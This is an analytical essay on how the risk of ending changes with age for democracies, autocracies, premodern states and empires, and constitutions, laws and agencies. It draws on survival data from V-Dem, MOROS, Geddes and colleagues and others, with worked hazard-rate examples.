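Surviving one decline does not appear to make a country safe from another. Benin's democracy survived a decline from 2007 to 2012 but broke down in 2019. India's recovered after 1976, when Indira Gandhi's government was ruling under a state of emergency, but V-Dem's experts moved the country into the autocratic category in 2019, when its democracy was 43 years old by their count. Two cases are too few to measure how common relapse is, but they give reason not to assume that institutions grow stronger with each crisis they survive.

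### The United States in 2025

The United States is older and richer than any democracy in Treisman's list of failures, so its latest V-Dem ratings are a test of these findings. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) report in *Democracy Report 2026* that the country lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in more than fifty years, and that its overall score fell back to its 1965 level. V-Dem has recorded only six larger one-year falls since 2000, five in military coups and one when Tunisia's president seized power.

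The United States fell from liberal democracy to electoral democracy, which is not a breakdown in V-Dem's terms because a breakdown is a move from democracy to autocracy. V-Dem requires an electoral democracy to have free elections, voting rights and basic political freedoms. A liberal democracy must also have effective limits on the executive and equal protection of civil liberties. Nord and colleagues found the worst damage in the legislature's ability to restrain the president, where the score fell by a third in one year. They wrote that the electoral parts of the index remained stable "for now."

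Falls of this kind are more common than breakdowns. The number of liberal democracies dropped from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025, while the total number of democracies fell only from 95 in 2016 to 87.

The new classification is also uncertain. V-Dem marks the United States, like Canada and the United Kingdom, as a country that could still belong in the higher category, because the range of error around its scores crosses the dividing line. A researcher who counted every move across that line as the end of a liberal democracy would mistake some measurement errors for endings.

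Treisman's estimate of 0.07% a year was for a fall into autocracy, so the events of 2025 do not contradict it. They do not confirm it either, because a breakdown in any single year would be unlikely even at a hazard of 10%. But the US loss of liberal status does show that being richer and older than previous cases offers little protection. When Treisman wrote, the richest country to have lost liberal status was Poland, with an income of $25,000, and the oldest liberal democracy to have lost it was Portugal, at 44 years. The United States had an income of $55,000 in 2018 and, by V-Dem's count at the time, would have been a liberal democracy for 57 years by 2025.

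Other ratings can differ because they measure different things. The Lexical Index mainly measures whether competitive elections take place, so a weaker legislature would not affect a country's score. Polity went further than V-Dem in 2020, when it classed the United States as no longer a democracy. Treisman rejected that decision as inconsistent with Polity's own criteria and earlier practice.

He also criticized some of V-Dem's expert judgements. Experts who score a country's past know what happened next, and may remember a society as divided because its democracy later collapsed. This would make breakdowns look more predictable than they were. He especially doubted V-Dem's measure of political polarization, which rated the United States in 2020 as more polarized than Rwanda in 1994, the year of the genocide.

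Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised a broader objection in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They examined facts that require less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy. They suggested that experts might instead have become more pessimistic. Carl Henrik Knutsen and other researchers connected with V-Dem replied that such indicators miss much of democratic erosion, and disputed the evidence that experts had become more biased.

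V-Dem guards against error by publishing a range of uncertainty for each score and by recalculating the whole dataset every year as more experts contribute. The ranges show how far experts disagree, but they would not reveal a mistake that most of the experts shared. The annual revision may correct the 2025 scores upward or downward.

V-Dem places the United States among 44 countries now in democratic decline. The new cases in 2025 also include Italy and the United Kingdom. When democracies of such different ages decline at the same time, a period effect is a more likely cause than age. This fits Boese and colleagues' finding that long experience of democracy does not clearly prevent a decline from starting.

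A forecast for the United States now has to take account of its democratic decline. Treisman's figure is based on little more than a country's wealth, growth and political history, while the 77% is based on declines in countries that were mostly poorer and had less experience of democracy. The true risk of breakdown probably lies well above the first figure and well below the second, and no existing study narrows the range much further. The midterm elections in November 2026, the first national vote of President Trump's second term, will show whether the electoral parts of the system remain as stable as V-Dem found them.

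Losing liberal status has led to very different outcomes elsewhere. Hungary and Poland both became democracies around 1990 and had incomes of about $25,000 when their ratings fell in the second half of the 2010s. V-Dem has classed Hungary as an autocracy since 2018, while Poland remained a democracy and has begun to reverse its decline. A forecast based only on their ages and incomes in 2015 would have given them almost the same chance of survival.

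## Are long-lived autocracies harder to overthrow?

New autocracies are usually more fragile than old ones, but much of the difference may come from the kind of regime each was at the start. There is a stronger case that individual dictators become harder to overthrow over time, because they can use their years in office to weaken the people best placed to remove them.

### The end of a ruler and the end of a regime

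Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, use Egypt and Iran to distinguish the fall of a ruler from the fall of a regime. They define a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that determine which group supplies the leaders and how far that group can constrain them. Egypt's regime survived when Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat in 1981 and Hosni Mubarak took over from within the same inner circle. Iran's regime ended in 1979, when the Shah fled and clerics replaced his monarchy with a different autocracy. The paper's data cover 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010.

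Only about 45% of leadership changes in these autocracies also ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy. Rulers lasted about seven years on average before being ousted, while the median regime lasted 14. The median unbroken period without democracy, which may include several regimes, was 23 or 28 years, depending on the dataset. Venezuela's government initially outlasted its ruler. After American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over.

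Researchers also disagree about when a regime ends, which affects how old regimes seem to be when they fall. Geddes and colleagues treat the Shah's Iran as one regime that began under his father in 1925 and fell at the age of 53. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) divides the same monarchy at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953, which gives three regimes that ended at about 16, 12 and 25 years old. *Multiple Measurements, Elusive Agreement, and Unstable Outcomes in the Study of Regime Change* (Lueders and Lust, 2017) compared measures from 13 datasets and found very little agreement on when regimes had changed. When Lueders and Lust repeated nine published studies with alternative measures, the findings often did not hold up.

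### How a dictator can become too strong to remove

Bienen and van de Walle (1989), in *Time and Power in Africa*, found that African leaders' risk of losing power fell the longer they had ruled. Time already in power was the best predictor of whether a leader would lose it in a given period, while differences between countries and leaders had little effect. Sorting could still explain part of the decline, because some differences between leaders, such as a talent for spotting plots, are hard to measure.

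Svolik's theory of dictatorship gives a reason to expect real hardening. He introduced the model in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009) and developed it in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). A dictator starts out sharing power with the allies who helped him take office. He can gain power at their expense, for example by putting a relative in charge of the secret police. The allies can deter him only by threatening a coup, which is dangerous to attempt, and they can't always tell a routine appointment from a power grab. If they let enough power grabs pass, they lose the means to remove him. Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the allies' threat is credible and "established" once it no longer is.

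Armed insiders are a danger to dictators. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and almost half involved the military.

In a simplified version of the theory, allies remove contested dictators at a rate of 10% a year, while another 5% a year become established and then face a risk of only 1% a year. Two-thirds of dictators would fall before becoming established. Among those still in office, the average hazard would drop to 5.3% after ten years and 2.4% after twenty. Part of that drop is due to sorting, but each dictator who becomes established also reduces his own hazard from 10% to 1%.

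Temporary protection from coups would therefore have a lasting effect. If a foreign power prevented coups for a new dictator's first ten years, and he used the time to undermine his allies at the usual rate, his expected hazard afterwards would be 6.5%. If his survival prospects had been fixed from the start, it would still be 10%. He becomes safer over time only because he takes power from others, so a dictator who left his allies' forces intact would be no safer after another decade in office.

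Alexander Lukashenko, who has ruled Belarus since 1994, may be an established dictator in this sense. Baturo and Olar describe how he survived mass protests after a rigged election in 2020, when the only notable defector from the elite was a former minister of culture. His survival fits the theory, although one case cannot show why his allies stayed loyal.

### Regime types and the effect of age

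A dictator can protect himself from his allies without making the regime safer. Geddes and colleagues compare the risks to the ruler and to the regime across four main types of autocracy, excluding rulers who died naturally or fell to a foreign invasion.

| Type of regime | Who holds power | Ruler's risk of ouster | Regime's risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchy | A royal family | About 5% a year | About 2% a year |
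| Dominant-party | A ruling party | Slightly higher than in monarchies | Well below the ruler's |
| Military | Officers who can constrain the leader | 16–20% a year | About 13% a year |
| Personalist | One dictator, civilian or military | Similar to the regime's | Similar to the ruler's |

The median military or personalist regime lasted only eight years. A personalist regime usually falls with its ruler, because it has no strong party or officer corps to carry on without him.

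Differences this large will make old autocracies look safer even if no regime becomes more durable with age. If a group starts with equal numbers of military regimes failing at 13% a year and monarchies failing at 2%, its combined hazard is 7.5% at first. It falls to 4.7% after ten years and 3.1% after twenty, when nine in ten survivors are monarchies. The effect of age in this example disappears once a researcher separates the two types.

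Regime type explains some of the apparent hardening, but it is unclear whether any would remain in real data after accounting for type. Geddes and colleagues give only a single average rate for each type, which cannot show whether a thirty-year-old military regime is safer than a new one. Djuve and colleagues include age in their statistical models because they assume young regimes are more fragile, but their tables don't report the size of the effect.

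Period effects also explain some of it. Djuve and colleagues found that regime breakdowns were frequent from 1913 to 1995 and have been much rarer since. Twelve of the 19 monarchies in Geddes and colleagues' data collapsed, but the number of monarchies has been stable for about fifty years. Libya's monarchy fell in 1969 at the age of 17 and Ethiopia's in 1974 after many centuries, which suggests that the danger came from the period rather than from their age.

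Lasting might make a party regime more durable by changing what its officials expect. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible power sharing and the longevity of authoritarian rule*, argues that a dictator can credibly promise to share power only if his allies expect the party to last. An ambitious official will wait ten years for a ministry if he believes the party will still be there to appoint him, and while he waits he has a reason not to join a coup. If officials base that belief on how long the party has already ruled, each further year makes them more patient. What they learn from the regime's age then makes it harder to overthrow, because they are the people who could bring it down. The process can reverse quickly if they start to expect defeat.

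### Durability from a violent beginning

Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) that some autocracies last because of how they began. In their account, revolutionaries who try to transform society by force provoke violent resistance, often including a civil war or foreign invasion. If the new regime survives, it emerges with a cohesive elite and an army and police that the revolutionaries built and that are loyal to them. The fight also destroys the churches, landowners, rival parties or other groups that an opposition could have formed around. Their main examples include China, Vietnam and Cuba.

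If they are right, a revolutionary regime that has lasted sixty years is safe because of its origins, and its age is only evidence of them. It would already have been safe at fifteen, once it had beaten its enemies, and safer than an ordinary dictatorship that had been in power for forty years. Similarly, a long-lived democracy in Svolik's split-population model may have been secure from its first day.

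Revolutionary regimes can start with a very high hazard, however. The Khmer Rouge held Cambodia for less than four years before Vietnam invaded, and the Taliban's first government in Afghanistan lasted five before the American-led invasion of 2001. Such wars may strengthen the regimes that survive them, or may only destroy those that were weak to begin with. In either case, a regime that avoids such a war would not gain the same strengths by growing old.

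### Succession, isolation and decaying parties

Even an established dictator becomes more likely to die as he ages. A 50-year-old man in a rich country has roughly a 0.5% chance of dying within a year, and an 80-year-old about 6%. If the annual risk from his allies stays at 1%, a dictator's total annual hazard rises from about 1.5% at age 50 to 7% at age 80.

An autocrat's death need not end the regime. Hafez al-Assad died in 2000 after nearly thirty years in power, and his son Bashar ruled Syria for another 24. The 45% figure for leadership changes that ended a regime does not measure the danger of succession, since it includes rulers who lost office only because their regime had collapsed.

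How a handover goes depends a lot on who is left to manage it. PRI (2022), a US public radio outlet, describes research by Leber and colleagues on China's three leadership transitions since Mao Zedong. In their account, experienced senior figures with their own networks of supporters can restrain a leader if they trust each other enough to act together. The power-sharing arrangement that followed Mao's death lasted over three decades. But a dictator has to weaken such figures to become established in Svolik's sense, so protecting himself from a coup may leave nobody able to arrange an orderly succession.

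They may also leave him badly informed. Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe that dictators almost always end up surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates, and that their ministries and intelligence services fail to warn them. A ruler in that position faces little danger from his colleagues but may not notice a failing economy or a demoralized army until it is too late.

Ruling parties can also lose control. In *Electoral Volatility and Regime Survival in Competitive Authoritarian Regimes*, Kim, Bernhard and Hicken (2022) studied 111 regimes that let opposition parties compete on unfair terms. These regimes often survive by giving some opponents jobs and favours in return for not seriously challenging them. Democratization became more likely when the ruling party lost seats while seats also shifted among the existing opposition parties. Kim, Bernhard and Hicken interpret this as a sign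 that the party can no longer manage its opponents. This can happen however long the party has ruled, so its last few election results may predict its future better than its years in power.

### How many falls would it take?

Several autocracies have fallen after more than forty years.

| Regime | In power | Age at its end | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1917–1991 | 74 | Economic crisis, a failed coup and the departure of its republics |
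| Mexico's ruling party | 1929–2000 | 71 | Defeat in a presidential election |
| Assad family, Syria | 1970–2024 | 54 | Rebel offensive |
| Pahlavi monarchy, Iran | 1925–1979 | 53 | Mass protests and strikes |
| Muammar Qaddafi, Libya | 1969–2011 | 42 | Rebellion with foreign air support |

The Soviet Union had some of the late weaknesses described above. Three elderly leaders died within 28 months before Mikhail Gorbachev took over in 1985. His reforms also moved the country towards a mixture of democratic and autocratic rule, and Djuve and colleagues find that such mixed regimes are the most likely to break down.

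But age alone does not explain the communist collapse. Geddes and colleagues count 16 communist regimes in 1988, of which 11 ended within a few years. Those 11 ranged in age from the Soviet Union, at over 70 years old, to Afghanistan's government, at under 20. Levitsky and Way's argument explains the collapse somewhat better. The regimes that the Soviet army had installed in Eastern Europe fell, while those in China, Cuba and Vietnam survived. Yet the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had their own revolutions and fell anyway. Levitsky and Way accept that the effects of a revolution fade as the founding generation dies.

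Syria is evidence against the idea that surviving a crisis makes a regime stronger. Assad survived more than a decade of civil war with help from Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. In late 2024, with Russia occupied in Ukraine and Hezbollah badly weakened by war with Israel, rebels took Damascus in under two weeks. Much of Assad's army did not fight. The regime had relied heavily on its foreign allies to survive, and the war had not made it strong enough to manage without them.

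None of these cases refutes the claim that old autocracies have a low hazard, because a list of falls leaves out the years in which other old regimes survived. If we observe twenty old autocracies for twenty years, replacing each one that falls with another of similar age, we have 400 years at risk. At a hazard of 1% a year, we would expect about four falls and have only a 2% chance of seeing none.

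If the hazard were 1% a year, nine or more falls would happen only about 2% of the time, so that many would be strong evidence of a higher hazard, but not that old autocracies are as fragile as others. The median regime life of 14 years implies an average hazard of about 5% a year, which would produce around 20 falls. Twelve or fewer would still suggest that the old regimes were safer than average, and 13 or more would leave the question open.

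These thresholds assume that regimes fall independently. If each of the 16 communist regimes had faced a separate 2% annual risk, we would expect about one to fall in four years, but 11 did. One shared shock of that size could cause enough falls to exceed the threshold while revealing very little about the hazard in ordinary years, so a convincing test would need falls spread across several unrelated crises.

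## Do states and empires weaken with age?

A state can outlive many regimes, because a coup replaces the people in charge but usually leaves the country's borders, taxes and courts in place. States end when a neighbour conquers them or they break apart. *Theories and Models*, a book chapter on societal collapse, explains that Taleb expects civilisations to age in reverse, which would make the oldest ones the safest. Most researchers who have measured the lifetimes of past states instead report either a constant hazard or one that rises with age.

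### Empires with a constant hazard

In *The Life-Spans of Empires*, Arbesman (2011) fitted an exponential distribution, which implies a constant hazard, to the lifetimes of ancient empires. His data, from the political scientist Rein Taagepera, covered 41 or 42 empires (later authors give different counts) between 3000 BC and AD 600. The mean lifetime was about 220 years, which implies a hazard of about 0.45% a year at any age. According to a commentary reproduced in Isegoria's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Arbesman admits that more complex equations fit the lifetimes more precisely.

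Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the past five thousand years. Their mean lifetime was 298 years and their median 210, almost exactly what a constant hazard would give. The standard deviation was 310 years, close to the mean, as expected in an exponential distribution. A test of the largest gap between the observed and fitted curves found no significant difference. Ciliberti explains the result much as Van Valen did for species, by arguing that an empire competes with neighbours that keep changing too.

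The close match between mean and standard deviation depends heavily on two entries, the Pandyan dynasty in south India and Elam in ancient Iran. If each lasted 2,000 years, leaving them out lowers the mean only from 298 to 277 years but the standard deviation to about 250. Like the oldest companies, they lasted too long to fit a constant hazard shared by the whole group. Under that hazard, an empire has roughly a 1 in 800 chance of lasting 2,000 years, so we would expect 0.2 of them among 168. Either some empires were much sturdier than others, or historians have joined several states under one name.

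### A risk that rises for two centuries

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), using two larger databases. They took 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800 from the Mortality of States dataset (MOROS), and 291 polities from Seshat, a databank that archaeologists and historians maintain. They estimated the risk of ending at each age from the spread of lifespans. In both databases, the risk rose steeply over about the first two centuries and then levelled off. The paper describes this as "some benefit of youth" that fades, in a passage quoted in Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024).

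Luke Kemp, one of the researchers, describes two checks in *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (Bangladesh Post, 2025), a reprint of his BBC article. The pattern remained when the researchers left out dynasties, which often fall because of a family quarrel over the succession. They also used both the earliest and latest credible dates for each state's beginning and end. Harper's *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, a separate study of civilisations between 3000 BC and AD 1000, likewise found endings concentrated at older ages.

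The table compares the two patterns. The first column of figures uses Arbesman's mean. The second is an invented example with almost the same mean. Its hazard rises linearly for 200 years and then stays level.

| | Constant hazard | Rising, then level |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard at founding | 0.45% a year | 0.2% a year |
| Hazard at age 100 | 0.45% a year | 0.4% a year |
| Hazard from age 200 | 0.45% a year | 0.6% a year |
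| Chance of ending within 50 years | 20% | 12% |
| Chance of reaching 200 | 40% | 45% |
| Chance of reaching 500 | 10% | 7% |
| Chance of another century at age 200 | 63% | 55% |

For 41 empires, one of these curves predicts about eight endings in the first 50 years and the other about five, a difference that chance could easily hide. For 324 states, they predict 66 and 38. Arbesman could therefore have missed a rise of this size because he had so few cases. A small sample explains Ciliberti's result less convincingly, since the curves predict 34 and 20 early endings for 168 empires. The studies probably also disagree because they counted different things.

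### How historians' choices could produce either curve

Kemp (2024) explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* that its dates follow the periods on which experts broadly agree, and that those experts seldom define what ends a state. Rome's change from republic to empire can count as an ending, as can a coup that brings a new dynasty to power in China. Ciliberti's data also list each Chinese dynasty separately, but they combine the Roman and Byzantine empires.

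Merging states can create a rise followed by a plateau even if nothing weakens. Suppose dynasties have a constant hazard of 1% a year, and historians put every two successive dynasties under one name. The combined state ends only when its second dynasty does. A new state is still in its first dynasty and can't end yet, but the older it gets, the more likely it is to be in its second. If λ is the hazard of each dynasty, the hazard of the combined state at age t is

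h(t) = λ²t/(1 + λt).

This hazard rate starts at zero, reaches 0.5% a year at age 100 and 0.67% at age 200, and then rises slowly towards 1%. Scheffer and colleagues left out dynasties, but that would not rule this out, because the remaining states may each contain several regimes.

Splitting one state into several has the opposite effect. If historians count a new state after every coup, a weak old state re-enters the records as a young one. If it then collapses, the collapse raises the hazard rate at young ages and hides any real weakening with age.

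The loss of short-lived states from the record could also produce the rise in hazard. A kingdom that lasted 20 years had little time to build monuments or appear in its neighbours' chronicles. Suppose every state has a constant hazard of 0.5% a year, and its chance of entering the database is proportional to its lifespan up to 200 years. A state lasting 50 years then has a one in four chance of being included. The apparent hazard is zero at founding, 0.16% at age 50, 0.28% at age 100 and 0.5% from age 200 onwards. Scheffer and colleagues found the same shape, but the example requires losses as heavy as 37% of all states. If lost records are the cause, the rise should be weaker in centuries with plentiful written sources.

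The entry rules for MOROS may exclude further early failures. To be included, a state had to rule more than one city and have institutions that could work without the ruler's charisma, so a conqueror's realm that fell apart at his death might never qualify.

Some very old states are missing as well. Kemp excluded 30 polities because their dates were too uncertain or it was unclear whether they were states. They include Elam and the Venetian Empire, and Ciliberti lists Elam and the Republic of Venice among his five longest-lived empires. Leaving out long survivors raises the estimated hazard at high ages, so both kinds of omission make states appear to weaken with age.

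A stricter definition of an ending would help. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that documents MOROS, describes a "minimalist" version in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. A rise in hazard with age that also appeared in this version would be hard to attribute to palace coups. MOROS also has a subset of 59 "mega-empires" that exceeded a million square kilometres. CSER advises researchers to analyse all the versions, because survival may differ between them.

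Chinese history shows how much depends on these choices. In the press release *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023), Chi Xu, another of the researchers, says that dynasties over the past two millennia had an upper limit of around 300 years. But the Han dynasty ruled for about four centuries, with one interruption early in the first century AD, so it exceeds the limit unless historians count it as two dynasties. Chance could also produce an apparent limit. If 22 dynasties each had a constant hazard of 1% a year, there would be a one in three chance that none lasted beyond 300 years. Kemp summarizes an earlier study that fitted a power law to the lifetimes of 22 Chinese dynasties, which implies that the hazard falls with age.

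*Here today, gone tomorrow* (Haywood) found that emperors' reigns between 221 BC and AD 1911 ended at a constant rate, however long they had already lasted, with a half-life of ten years. If each succession carried the same risk of ending the dynasty, dynasties would have a constant hazard too. They would weaken with age only if some source of weakness built up from one reign to the next.

### What might make a state weaker

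Scheffer and colleagues propose several problems that could build up as a state ages. Farmers may exhaust the soil or cut down the forests, leaving less to fall back on in a drought. Elites may take a growing share of the wealth through institutions designed to extract it, so that other people have less reason to defend the state. A government may also add officials and rules to solve each new problem until it can't afford them. This last idea comes from the archaeologist Joseph Tainter and inspired *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*.

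The survival data don't test any of these mechanisms, because they contain only the dates when states began and ended. Even a real rise in the hazard would not prove that states lose resilience, the ability to recover from shocks. An old state might recover as well as ever but face more shocks, for instance because its wealth attracts invaders. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to compare how the same society responds to similar shocks at different times.

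*Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) uses yearly data on construction and climate in the southwestern United States over eight centuries, a period with five major social transformations. It tests for what ecologists call critical slowing down, in which a system near a tipping point takes longer to recover from disturbances. A disturbance that shrinks by half each year is down to 3% of its original size after five years, while one that shrinks by 10% each year is still at 59%. The paper reports this loss of resilience before all but one of the transformations.

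This is much better evidence of weakening than a curve of lifespans, but it doesn't show that age was the cause. The researchers looked back from each transformation, and a society that weakens shortly before its end could have begun to weaken at any age. If decline were equally likely to begin in any year, slow recovery would still come before most collapses, and the hazard would be roughly constant once enough time had passed for a decline to run its course. Kemp reports that the Pueblo cycles lasted two centuries on average, and in support he cites a database of historical crises whose polities lasted 201 years on average, but neither average shows how the hazard changed with age.

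Structural-demographic theory offers a more specific reason why danger might build up over two centuries. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* explains that the theory attributes instability to falling living standards, too many people competing for elite positions, and a state running out of money. These pressures rise and fall together in cycles of two to three centuries. In the simulation in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, small states that start with few people collapse after about 500 years. Their successors last only about 200 because they start with larger populations and run out of elite positions sooner. If this is right, a state's age matters less than how crowded it was when it began.

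Only 30% of the simulated states collapsed in this way, and the rest fell to growing neighbours. A state's risk of ending might therefore combine an internal risk that rises with age and a risk of conquest that depends mainly on its neighbours. Databases that separated the two would be much more informative, and Kemp lists coding causes as a next step for MOROS.

Outward strength may be a poor guide to either danger. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) presents a theoretical model in which a state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful, because the inequality that supports them also gives other factions a reason to rebel. Ciliberti measured an empire's size by the number of modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically stayed at their largest size until they ended, so their borders often gave no warning. Longer-lived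 empires shrank over the last fifth of their lives.

### What the plateau means

In Scheffer and colleagues' results, a state's risk of ending stops rising after about 200 years, though it stays higher than a new state's. In the table's example, a state aged 200 and a state aged 800 both have a remaining half-life of about 116 years. The phrase "shelf life" in Resilience's title is therefore misleading, because there is no particular age at which a state older than 200 is likely to end.

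A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles about every six to seven years after infancy, according to the press release. In the example, about one state in 270 would reach 1,000 years, compared with about one in 160,000 if the hazard kept climbing in a straight line after age 200 instead of levelling off. *The vulnerability of aging states* says that the levelling-off allows some states "to persist for millennia". At the example's hazard of 0.6% a year, however, a state would be extremely unlikely to last 2,000 years. States that last that long probably had a lower hazard than most.

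As with listed companies, the hazard for the group may stay level while individual states keep weakening, if sorting offsets this. It may also stay level because some states weaken while others reform. Tim Lenton, another member of the team, says that some societies survived crises and lived much longer, "but they had to reinvent themselves in the process". A researcher who counts each reinvention as the end of one state and the start of another would miss this kind of recovery.

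A long history of statehood may even help a country recover after its government falls. *The Age of the State and Sociopolitical Destabilization* cites Francis Fukuyama's observation that the United States had far more success rebuilding Japan and Germany after the Second World War than building states from scratch. Japan and Germany were also industrial countries with educated populations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age. But it suggests that administrative skill can outlast the government that used it, which a dataset that ends at the government's fall would not capture.

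The evidence for a rising hazard comes from larger samples than the evidence for a constant one, but the gaps in the record all seem to bias the results towards a rising hazard. A constant hazard of somewhat under half a percent a year is a reasonable first estimate for a premodern state, with some allowance for lower risk in its early years. This estimate does not carry over directly to modern states, because neighbours conquered many of the premodern ones, and since 1945 very few states have permanently lost their independence this way. The danger from exhausted land or entrenched elites may not have fallen nearly as much as the danger of conquest.

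## Do laws and constitutions settle in after they are adopted?

Laws and constitutions are the closest precedent for most AI policy, and they tend to end sooner than the states that adopt them. Premodern states lasted two or three centuries on average. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) finds that only half of national constitutions last more than nineteen years. For several kinds of rule, the risk of ending seems to rise after adoption and then fall, as if the rule had settled in. But much of that fall could occur even if no rule became harder to repeal.

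### The risky adolescence of constitutions

Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton collected the dates and contents of constitutions from around the world, starting with the US Constitution of 1789. The University of Illinois News Bureau reported that their early list had about 760 documents. In these data, a constitution ends when another replaces it, but not when it is amended.

In *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), a blog post that quotes the book, Elkins writes that a constitution's hazard rises until age 15, when about 27 in every 1,000 die in a year, and then falls to about 20 in 1,000 by age 50. Divorce rates in Norway follow a similar path, but faster. Among couples who married in 1980, the rate peaked in the sixth year at 22 in 1,000.

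These rates are hard to reconcile with the book's median of nineteen years. If the hazard never rose above 2.7% a year, about 60% of constitutions would outlive their nineteenth year. The publisher's page for Elkins and colleagues' book gives the median as nine years, which fits even worse and is probably a misprint. An earlier working paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, gives a mean of 17 years. That is oddly low, since a few very old constitutions should pull the mean above the median. It may be a simple average that counts constitutions still in force only for the years they have lasted so far. The shape of the hazard curve is therefore more useful here than its exact height.

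Constitutions are most at risk in adolescence, according to the later estimate. Ginsburg told the News Bureau that there was "a lot of infant mortality" among them, but their average life can be short without a high risk in infancy.

The decline after age 15 is also modest, since a constitution at 50 still faces about three-quarters of the peak risk. Sorting could easily account for a drop of that size, because countries differ widely in how long their constitutions last. The News Bureau reported average lifespans of about ten years in Africa and 12.4 in Latin America, and a new constitution about every three years in Haiti. The constitutions that reach 50 come mostly from the safer countries, so the drop is not evidence that individual constitutions grow more durable with age.

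Some constitutions may even become more vulnerable as they age. In *Constitutional Amendment Versus Constitutional Replacement*, Law and Whalen compare constitutions that change through frequent small adjustments with others that change rarely but drastically. They conclude that demand for change builds up and leads to periodic upheaval if small amendments don't satisfy it. A constitution that nobody can amend might therefore look most stable shortly before it is replaced.

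### Inclusion, detail and flexibility

In their working paper, Elkins and colleagues treat an ambitious executive as the main threat to a constitution. A president who wants a third term, for example, may find it easier to write a new constitution than to obey the old one. Wars and other crises also make replacement more likely.

Constitutions tend to last longer when their adoption is inclusive, their text is detailed, and their amendment procedure is flexible. Inclusive adoption gives more groups a reason to defend the result, detail leaves less for rivals to dispute later, and flexible amendment lets a government fix a problem without writing a new constitution.

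In a paper described in The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton note that the US Constitution, the oldest, was adopted by a small group, isn't very detailed and is exceedingly hard to change. They consider Norway's constitution of 1814, the second oldest, a better model. (Norway's foreign ministry funded the programme that published the paper, according to The Local.) The US Constitution is one exception among hundreds of cases, so it doesn't refute the general tendency for inclusive, detailed and flexible constitutions to last longer. But countries that can bring rival groups together to write a constitution may already be more peaceful than others. If so, copying the procedure elsewhere would achieve less than we would expect from the data.

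The benefit of flexibility also depends partly on how researchers define the end of a constitution. Mexico has amended its 1917 constitution more than 200 times but never replaced it. A researcher who counts only replacements would record one constitution more than a century old, even though much of it has changed.

*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan 2008) measures how long major American laws lasted before Congress amended them. Laws written by diverse coalitions were amended sooner than those written by strong, unified coalitions. Divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate at the time of enactment also affected the risk of amendment.

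This seems to contradict the finding that inclusion helps constitutions last, but the two studies count different events. The study of laws counts an amendment as the end of the original bargain, although amending a constitution may save it. A broad coalition may well produce a law that Congress keeps adjusting but never repeals. Predicting whether a rule will remain in force in some form therefore takes different evidence from predicting whether its exact terms will survive.

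### Programmes and agencies in their first decades

In a 2010 study, Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed American federal programmes after enactment. An interview from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, summarizes their results. In each of its first ten years, a programme has a 4–5% chance of changing or ending, including a 1% chance of ending. Programmes that survive for a decade or so are much more likely to continue unchanged. About 15% of programmes end within 20 years.

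The termination figures alone don't show that the rate falls with age. If 1% of programmes ended each year for the first ten years, the rate would have to drop to about 0.6% in the second decade for the twenty-year total to be 15%. But a constant rate of 0.8%, which rounds to 1%, gives the same total. The case for settling in therefore depends mainly on alterations, which are far more common than terminations.

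Other work suggests that the risk starts low. According to the Niskanen interview, Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead find in their book *Congress in Reverse* that a law's chance of repeal starts rising as soon as the president signs it, and later declines. In *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), Daniel Carpenter and David Lewis predict a similar rise and fall for government agencies. They were testing the economist Anthony Downs's claim that "the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die".

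In Carpenter and Lewis's model, politicians wait to close an agency until they have learned how well it works, because closing it is costly and hard to undo. A much simpler version shows why this makes the hazard rise and then fall. It assumes that half of all agencies make a serious mistake every five years on average, that the other half make one every hundred years, and that legislators close any agency after its second mistake. The group's hazard is zero at founding, peaks at 4.4% a year after about six and a half years, and falls to 1.5% by age 20 and 0.5% by age 30. It falls because legislators have already closed most of the mistake-prone agencies, not because any agency has become more competent or better defended.

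### When the other side takes power

Age also matters less than who has governed since. A new law's supporters usually still hold office, so it faces little danger until they lose an election. Maltzman and Shipan found that later political conditions and court actions changed a law's chance of being amended. Political turnover in Congress and the White House was also one of the main causes of agency closures. More than half of the federal agencies founded after 1946 and listed in the government's manual had closed by 1997.

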